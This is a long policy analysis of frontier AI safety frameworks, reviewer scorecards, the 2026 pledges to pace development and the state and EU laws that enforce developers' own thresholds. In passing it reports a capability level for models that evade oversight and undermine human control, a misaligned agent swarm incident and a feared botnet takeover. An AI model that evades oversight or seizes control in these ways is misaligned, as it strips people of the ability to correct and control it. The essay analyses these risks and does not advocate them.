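When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves extra safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

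Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by ten points between assessments, and the alert is at 70. If progress doubles to 20 points, a model that scores 69 will set off no alert and could reach 89 before the next assessment. The alert should then be at 60. The framework allows Google to adjust its alerts or test more often if progress speeds up, but this works only if Google has a reasonable idea of which score corresponds to the critical level.

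Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google released in March 2025, set off one of these alerts. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes Google's report that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google was testing whether a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. An alert means a model may soon reach the critical level, so it doesn't by itself rule out a release.

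Google has since reworded this trigger. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. But the current cyber level has no tenfold figure and refers to expected harm "at severe scale", which the framework doesn't quantify. The new wording is arguably better in principle, because harm is what people ultimately care about. However, harm is harder to test than the time and money a model saves an attacker, which researchers can at least estimate.

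In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm. One of them covers models that understand their situation and evade oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. This wording builds precautionary activation into the trigger. Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk, including the risk from its own internal use of the model.

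### What the reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit research organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

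They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

None of the 12 companies scored 25 percent or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

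Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and their scores depend partly on judgement. They published before Google and Meta released their current versions.

The Future of Life Institute's review is more recent and covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

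| Company | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

xAI's framework earned only one step more than Z.ai and Alibaba got for having none. The experts gave those two some credit for their safety teams. They also found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, as Stelling and colleagues had. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel did the grading.

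Readers have other reasons to treat the grades with care. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the review penalises companies that release their weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

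### The claim about nine companies out of 12

In September 2026, The Business Times' opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claimed in a picture caption that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. The caption gives no source, and no known study supports these numbers.

The closest match is the Future of Life Institute's review, published two months earlier. In it, the institute says that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite their competitors. The experts described this as moving the goalposts. Stelling and colleagues had also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. Neither finding matches the figure of nine out of 12. The caption's figure may combine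 the nine companies in the institute's review with the 12 that have published frameworks, but this is a guess.

Four out of nine is still a serious finding, since only five of the nine had a framework to weaken. The four cases aren't equally strong, however. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause even if other developers didn't, while OpenAI mainly added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards under certain conditions. Google's current framework is weaker than the promise it signed in Seoul, because it lets the company keep developing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, without safeguards against misuse, as long as the company considers the model's security adequate.

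### Cheap to join, or room to learn

One explanation for the wide adoption of these commitments is that their vague terms let companies sign without knowing or saying what they would have to give up. Another is that nobody knew how to write a precise threshold in 2024, so companies needed room to learn.

Painter's account supports the second explanation. He is METR's policy director and has helped many companies to write their policies, so he knows the difficulties at first hand, though he also has a stake in the approach. He was mainly concerned with thresholds that require a company to protect its models from theft. To write one, the company has to settle several things that are still uncertain:

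- Whether a model adds any danger. Companies ask whether a test shows real help with a weapon, or only what a novice could already find with a search engine.
- Which test can stand in for the danger. METR once designed research tasks that take experts eight hours, and AI models soon did about as well as people did in their first two. A test that models pass can no longer show that they are safe.
- How much security is enough. Protection against criminal hackers is one standard, but experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state at all, or for how long.
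- Whether the company can afford it. Painter described a start-up with about 30 people that might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security.

He suggested that companies might eventually base triggers on incident reports, or on how much their own staff use AI for research, because tests of models' abilities were becoming so hard to make. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found little agreement among experts about what companies should do when a model crosses a threshold.

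The scores from Stelling and colleagues help separate the two explanations. If companies were vague because they lacked knowledge, they should be vague about thresholds but fairly clear about matters other industries settled long ago, such as who makes a decision and who audits it. The scores for thresholds fit this prediction. Even a company that copied every competitor's best practice would score only 28 percent, so there was little good practice to copy. The low score could also mean that no company wanted to bind itself to a number, but the problems Painter describes are real.

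A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain the low governance scores. Companies didn't need new science to name the person who can stop a release, for example. A company could have reached 75 percent on governance by copying its competitors, yet the median was 20 percent, barely higher than for thresholds.

It is also hard to explain the missing frameworks by companies' need to learn more, because the deadline was a date and everyone could tell when it had arrived. Ten months after the deadline, six of the 16 signatories still had no policy listed by METR. Some of them may no longer have been building frontier models, but Z.ai and Mistral were prominent enough for the Future of Life Institute to include them in its review. Signing in Seoul was therefore a poor signal of what a company would do next.

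The need to learn explains much of the vagueness about where danger begins, while the ease of joining better explains the vagueness about who must act. These explanations are connected, because stricter terms could have kept small developers out. A precise security standard might have required the work of all 30 people at Painter's start-up but only 1 percent of the staff at a company with 3,000.

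Commitments that are easy to make may still change what companies do. In Painter's experience, writing a policy led companies to hire more people for security and safety, because managers could see that this work might one day delay their next model. He also thought it quite likely that developers would come under pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had crossed its own, and he wanted them to admit it openly if that happened. He thought it was good for a developer to say that it would follow its framework only if others did the same, as he remembered Google's latest version saying. Companies could then tell governments that they had specified the rules but had a coordination problem they couldn't solve alone.

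## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier development

Anthropic presented this coordination problem to the public in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. The company wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also wrote that AI might become able to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Over the next six months, Anthropic, its rivals and their employees made promises and appeals about slowing down, but few of these named a condition that anyone could tell had been met.

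### What Anthropic offered in June

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The passage doesn't specify how many developers would have to take part, and it describes a pause that Anthropic would consider worthwhile without promising to join one. Some people read the June statement as a firmer commitment, including Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, which calls it a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same.

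Those terms contain a participation condition but no capability threshold. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reports that Anthropic left the rules of a pause to be agreed later and planned to discuss coordination with policymakers, researchers and other companies. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that the company was deliberately vague and said only that the world should have the option to pause. The statement was vague, but Anthropic could hardly have set a shared trigger alone.

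A company risks little by making an offer with such a demanding participation condition. Lawfare notes that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked every developer to pause training for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. A company that expected the same result in 2026 could have made Anthropic's offer without meaning it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing days earlier, and described a joint pause as unlikely while three of the main developers were preparing to list.

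In an assurance game, such cheap offers could still help if rivals made them too.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter with 1,386 signatories listed on its website, asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no way to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They did not specify a level of danger that should trigger a slowdown or promise any action of their own.

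The list of names may have mattered more than the request. It includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The players in Morris and Shin's global games lack such knowledge. After the letter, each company could see that senior people at its rivals were worried too, but it still couldn't tell what would make any of them stop.

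### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

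Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Supporters of a conditional pause had said the same when GPT-4 was the benchmark. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment.

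His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, a lasting place inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

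Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever others did. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the rest of the plan was a request to everyone else. Amodei listed the three steps without attaching a capability threshold to any of them. He defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and having outsiders confirm it, so the plan depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

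Altman replied almost immediately. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) quotes him as writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and reports that Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, also supported the idea. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion...* (ANI, September 2026), Altman also pledged to match the commitment on embedded evaluators, while Musk's post read "Dario is right". Only Altman's reply therefore included an action that people could later look for. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already backed the ability to slow down, though not necessarily its use, according to a comment that Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, added to the July letter.

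Donald Trump was sceptical of slowing down, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). None of these three accounts mentions a level of danger at which a company must slow down.

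### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay that proposed principles for legislation and described the steps Anthropic had begun to take voluntarily. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes the main step, which was to postpone the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

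As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The company was also moving staff to safety work and, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse.

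A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

| Statement | Trigger | Participation condition | Promised action | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Left for later agreement | Several well-resourced developers in several countries | Stop together | Each developer, once there are tools for it |
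| Employees' letter, July | None | None | None; a request to the US government | There is nothing to check |
| Amodei's first step, September | None needed; it applied at once | None | Give embedded evaluators lasting access | The evaluators |
| Amodei's other steps, September | None | Other companies and governments | Agree on standards and speed limits | Embedded evaluators, for companies that have them |
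| White House accord, September | None reported | None reported | Internal controls and common standards | An external auditor |
| Anthropic's delay, November | None to start it; it ends when Anthropic is satisfied | None | Begin pretraining at least six weeks late | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | None | Keep the model out of capabilities research | Nobody named |
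| OpenAI's proposed limit, November | A shared measure of ability, with no number yet | All frontier developers | Stop at the limit until safeguards are good enough | Nobody named |

Only the 14-day wait has a trigger that is usable today. Lacking one isn't always a fault, since Anthropic's delay took effect without a trigger and nobody could argue that its condition hadn't been met. But when managers decide at their own discretion when a delay starts and ends, rivals can't predict the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) about the companies' summer pauses. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought ad hoc decisions were only a good first step.

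### What embedded evaluators can find out

Amodei says embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Vonk describes the arrangement as giving evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model.

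Giving an outside evaluator a desk and a laptop costs Anthropic almost nothing, but the evaluator might find a broken promise, or a danger that the company would have preferred to describe itself. A company with a lot to hide would be reluctant to take that risk, so the access is a better signal than the June offer. The signal would be stronger if Anthropic couldn't withdraw the access. Because the commitment is voluntary, it can, although sending the evaluators away would be visible.

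A review by METR illustrates what such access can produce. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's commitment. It looked at internal data and interviewed staff. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

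This estimate is close to the trigger in Anthropic's own policy, which requires progress at twice the baseline rate, largely because of automated research. It can't establish whether Anthropic has reached the trigger, because the range runs from well below a doubling to well above, the policy refers to overall capabilities instead of well-specified tasks, and METR compared progress with the previous year, which may not match the policy's baseline. METR also found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Its eleven-week independent evaluation inside the company reduced uncertainty about how fast Anthropic was moving, but the meaning of the policy's threshold remains unclear.

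Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outside readers learned less than METR did. Some of that evidence may well be commercially sensitive. But evaluators can make conditional promises work only if they can tell rivals whether a company is keeping them.

With the payoffs of the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, evaluators could miss half of all violations and raise a false alarm one time in ten and still be good enough, because the two rates add up to less than two thirds. But evaluators who aren't allowed to report anything are no use to the rival, even if they see everything.

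### Did the delay happen?

Tech Trenches gives the sceptics' case most fully. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, so the company's own documents are the only source for both. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. Because only the months were published, a delay from "November to January" could last anywhere from under five weeks to 13.

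Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October partly supports the essay. As Tech Trenches quotes it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its new base model by "more than a month" to protect the weights better against theft. This fits the essay's account that the company decided before the original start date to delay by six weeks, partly for security. Amodei's other reason was alignment, which the blog's account of the filing doesn't mention.

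The blog treats the filing as evidence that Anthropic described the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. That is probably right, but the filing also makes it more credible that the delay was real. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal liability, which is why the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. It would also have been odd for Anthropic to invent the delay as publicity and disclose it first in the risk factors, five weeks before the essay.

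The filing can't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Large technical projects often run late, and a company whose security work was behind schedule could describe an ordinary delay as restraint. An embedded evaluator could examine this by comparing the original plan, the state of the preparations and the date the computers start running.

Sceptics also point to the timing. The June statement came three days after Anthropic's confidential filing for a listing, the September essay ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches says it can't prove that anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has so many launches and financial events. If a company had one such event every six weeks, nearly half of all days would fall within ten days of one.

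A better version of the objection is that announcing restraint may benefit the company. UA.News reports the common accusation of regulatory capture, in which a market leader shapes the rules to burden its competitors. If a public delay helps a company obtain favourable rules or attracts customers and investors, a company with no interest in safety might also choose to delay, and the delay loses much of its value as a signal. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. His reply is a reason to think capture is less likely to succeed, though companies could still be attempting it.

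Amodei argues in his defence that one company's example spreads. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If he is right, a company that acts alone can bring in others without making its commitment conditional on theirs. Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account.

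Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the mechanism appealing but flawed. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name the practices it admires, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by staying at the front to set an example, also encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up and that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

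### Fourteen days and a hundred employees

The 14-day wait has a fairly clear trigger, because a training run finishes on a particular day. It is less clear whether a model "advances the frontier" and which research would make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and this exemption could be wide because much safety research also improves capabilities, as Alaga and Schuett noticed in designing their coordinated pause. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei mentions an evaluator who could judge exemptions, but names nobody to check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did.

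At present, the 14-day wait slows research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research a tenth faster, the wait loses about a day and a half of progress. Even a company with no interest in pacing could accept that delay.

The rule would matter much more if AI systems began to build their successors quickly. If each generation must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast training becomes. A wait of 60 days, the shorter of the periods that Amodei wants Congress to require, would allow six. This explains his comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The 14-day rule is therefore easy to keep now but could become hard to keep later, and what Anthropic does then will be more informative than its decision to adopt the rule.

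Moving staff is a greater sacrifice from the start. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that the transfer of more than 100 others is under way. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. Engineers making models harder to steal have less time to make them more capable, so the loss to capability work is real if the transfers last.

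Outsiders can't easily tell whether moving employees off capabilities work will slow frontier development. Those employees can quietly move back, and Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can hire replacements. Some of the work they move to, such as securing model weights, is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, because a theft would give a competitor its most valuable asset.

### Who gave up ground

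Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over the closest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, six weeks of progress now equals about 12 weeks at the old pace.

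The true loss is probably smaller. UA.News reports that, according to Amodei's notes, smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. The delay also did not interrupt current sales. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and any revenue it loses will be from a model that customers would have bought in 2027. The hold on general releases affects customers sooner, because they have to wait for models Anthropic has already built.

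Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches.

OpenAI also made sacrifices when it paused training in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before Anthropic announced its delay.

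Google seems to have given up less. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google claimed ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google kept launching products while two of its main competitors held some back, but the releases don't show that it took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because companies prepare such models long in advance and Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's essay.

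The pledges illustrate how little one company's restraint may achieve, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's delay can make its own next model safer, but it makes the industry safer only if Anthropic would otherwise have been ahead or if other developers slow down in response. The delay is not conditional on their slowing down, and Anthropic has published no reward for rivals that follow or response to those that don't.

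### OpenAI's rising limit

OpenAI wants a limit that would apply to everyone. Altman and Brockman propose a series of capability thresholds, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor what their models are doing.

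Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability by log-perplexity. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A lower figure means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum log-perplexity.

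The table converts OpenAI's figures into more familiar terms, assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that score assigns to the correct token.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
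| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and on a concrete achievement that would let them pass it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. Pachocki hasn't set a first limit or a date.

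Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it without deciding what counts as a catastrophe, and it saturates more slowly than tests of particular skills. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

Comparing companies is much harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different developers' scores not directly comparable. The score is an average loss per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 350, their models score 0.80 and 0.69 respectively. Under a limit of 0.70,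 the second company would have to stop while the first could continue.

Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. It can't give that code to its competitors without revealing secrets, and a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly good score. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of texts and test every model on it. The developers would have to agree on its contents, and a company whose models specialise in code would prefer a different mixture from one whose models specialise in conversation.

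The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, despite everything OpenAI added in between. Developers that reached the limit would have a strong incentive to focus on later stages of training, which it wouldn't restrict. This is one reason Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

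Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains, either. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero error, but nobody knows what the lowest possible error is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. A developer 0.05 away from the limit therefore can't tell whether it would take a modest improvement or an enormous one to reach danger.

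OpenAI's published scores are a more credible signal than its call for limits. The company says the scores show competitors where it stands, and it can't take them back. But outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the internal code, so they have to trust OpenAI's measurements.

Altman and Brockman describe a limit relative to human intelligence, but a model's perplexity on OpenAI's code doesn't show how far it exceeds that intelligence. An agreement would need some way to connect the two. Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They don't explain how anyone would recognise in advance that a system would have that effect. As with the Charter's promise to stop competing, OpenAI's managers would have to make that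 judgement about their own company's most important project.

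## Writing the trigger into law

A law can take such judgements away from a company's managers, but lawmakers then have to choose a trigger and someone to check it. They can base the trigger on the computing power used to train a model or on tests of what the model can do.

### Counting operations or testing abilities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the reasons for using such thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and regulators can trace and count the chips used for training because only a few companies supply them.

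A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. Suppose developer A trains a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Developer B trains one with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵, and then gives it a little extra training in finding software flaws. A regulator tests both models on cyberattacks:

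| | Training compute | Above a limit of 10²⁶? | Test score | Above a threshold of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 30% | No |
| Developer B | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No | 60% | Yes |

The compute limit covers the safer model but not the more dangerous one. A limit of 10²⁵ would cover both, along with many harmless models.

But B can dispute its result much more easily than A can. If B's own staff got a score of 45 percent, and the regulator reached 60 percent only by giving the model better tools, each side can defend its figure. A would be far above the limit even if an inspector's estimate of its compute were 20 percent too high or too low. A also couldn't easily hide the training, which would take 100,000 chips about 87 days if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

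Researchers disagree about whether compute limits should count operations after pretraining, and regulators have to keep lowering the limits as training methods improve. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have governments revisit the threshold at least once a year, and two other researchers suggest every couple of months.

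Many researchers therefore treat compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Anthropic (2026) took this approach in its Advanced AI Framework of June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants to move to capability thresholds eventually. Until then, the rules would not cover a small firm with B's model, however dangerous the model was.

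### Laws that enforce a company's own thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The law doesn't name a capability at which a developer must stop. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but each developer decides which capabilities make one likely enough to matter.

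New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now closely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which was the only trigger that didn't depend on the developer's own framework.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and promise to go ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable under their own criteria. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

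| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | The framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk |
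| What they must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework | The Act and, for signatories, their own framework |
| Who checks | No compulsory outside audit; the attorney general enforces the law | No compulsory outside audit; a new state office oversees developers | The AI Office, which can test models itself; the code usually also calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

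Illinois's SB 315 builds on the same idea and appears to add an independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. An auditor can catch a company that ignores a clear rule. But if the rule requires "appropriate" measures against "severe" risk, almost anything the company does will pass, unless the auditor may also report that the rule is too vague to check.

### The reward for vague wording

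If the law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, the developer with the clearest framework can be the easiest to punish. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 percent on a named test until it has added a particular safeguard. Another promises to act if its leaders judge that the risk is severe. Both release a model that scores 60 percent, without the safeguard. An attorney general can use the test report to prove that the first developer broke its promise. Proving that the second did requires evidence that its leaders judged the risk to be severe.

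If the chance of a fine is 90 percent for the clear promise and 10 percent for the vague one, vague wording saves an expected $800,000 when the maximum fine is $1 million. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, a fine of 3 percent is $1.2 billion, and vague wording saves an expected $960 million. A larger fine therefore gives a developer more reason to keep a clear promise, but also more reason to avoid making one. California's fine is too small to have much of either effect, since a company that would lose $100 million by delaying a model will prefer to pay. SB 53 probably works mostly through publicity, which also favors vague promises because journalists and watchdogs find it easier to show that a company broke a precise one. For example, OpenAI could contest the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework was ambiguous.

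SB 53 offers some protection against this. A developer must include thresholds in its framework and can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which covers many honest disagreements about a borderline model. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and they may be the only people who can tell outsiders what managers knew.

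A developer can also rewrite its framework when a threshold gets close. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Even if SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, as long as it published its reasons.

The European code deals with vagueness more directly. Signatories have to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one their model hasn't reached. Each company still chooses where to set the tiers, but it has to justify its choices to a regulator, the AI Office, which can compare them with other companies' choices.

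### Amodei's five principles

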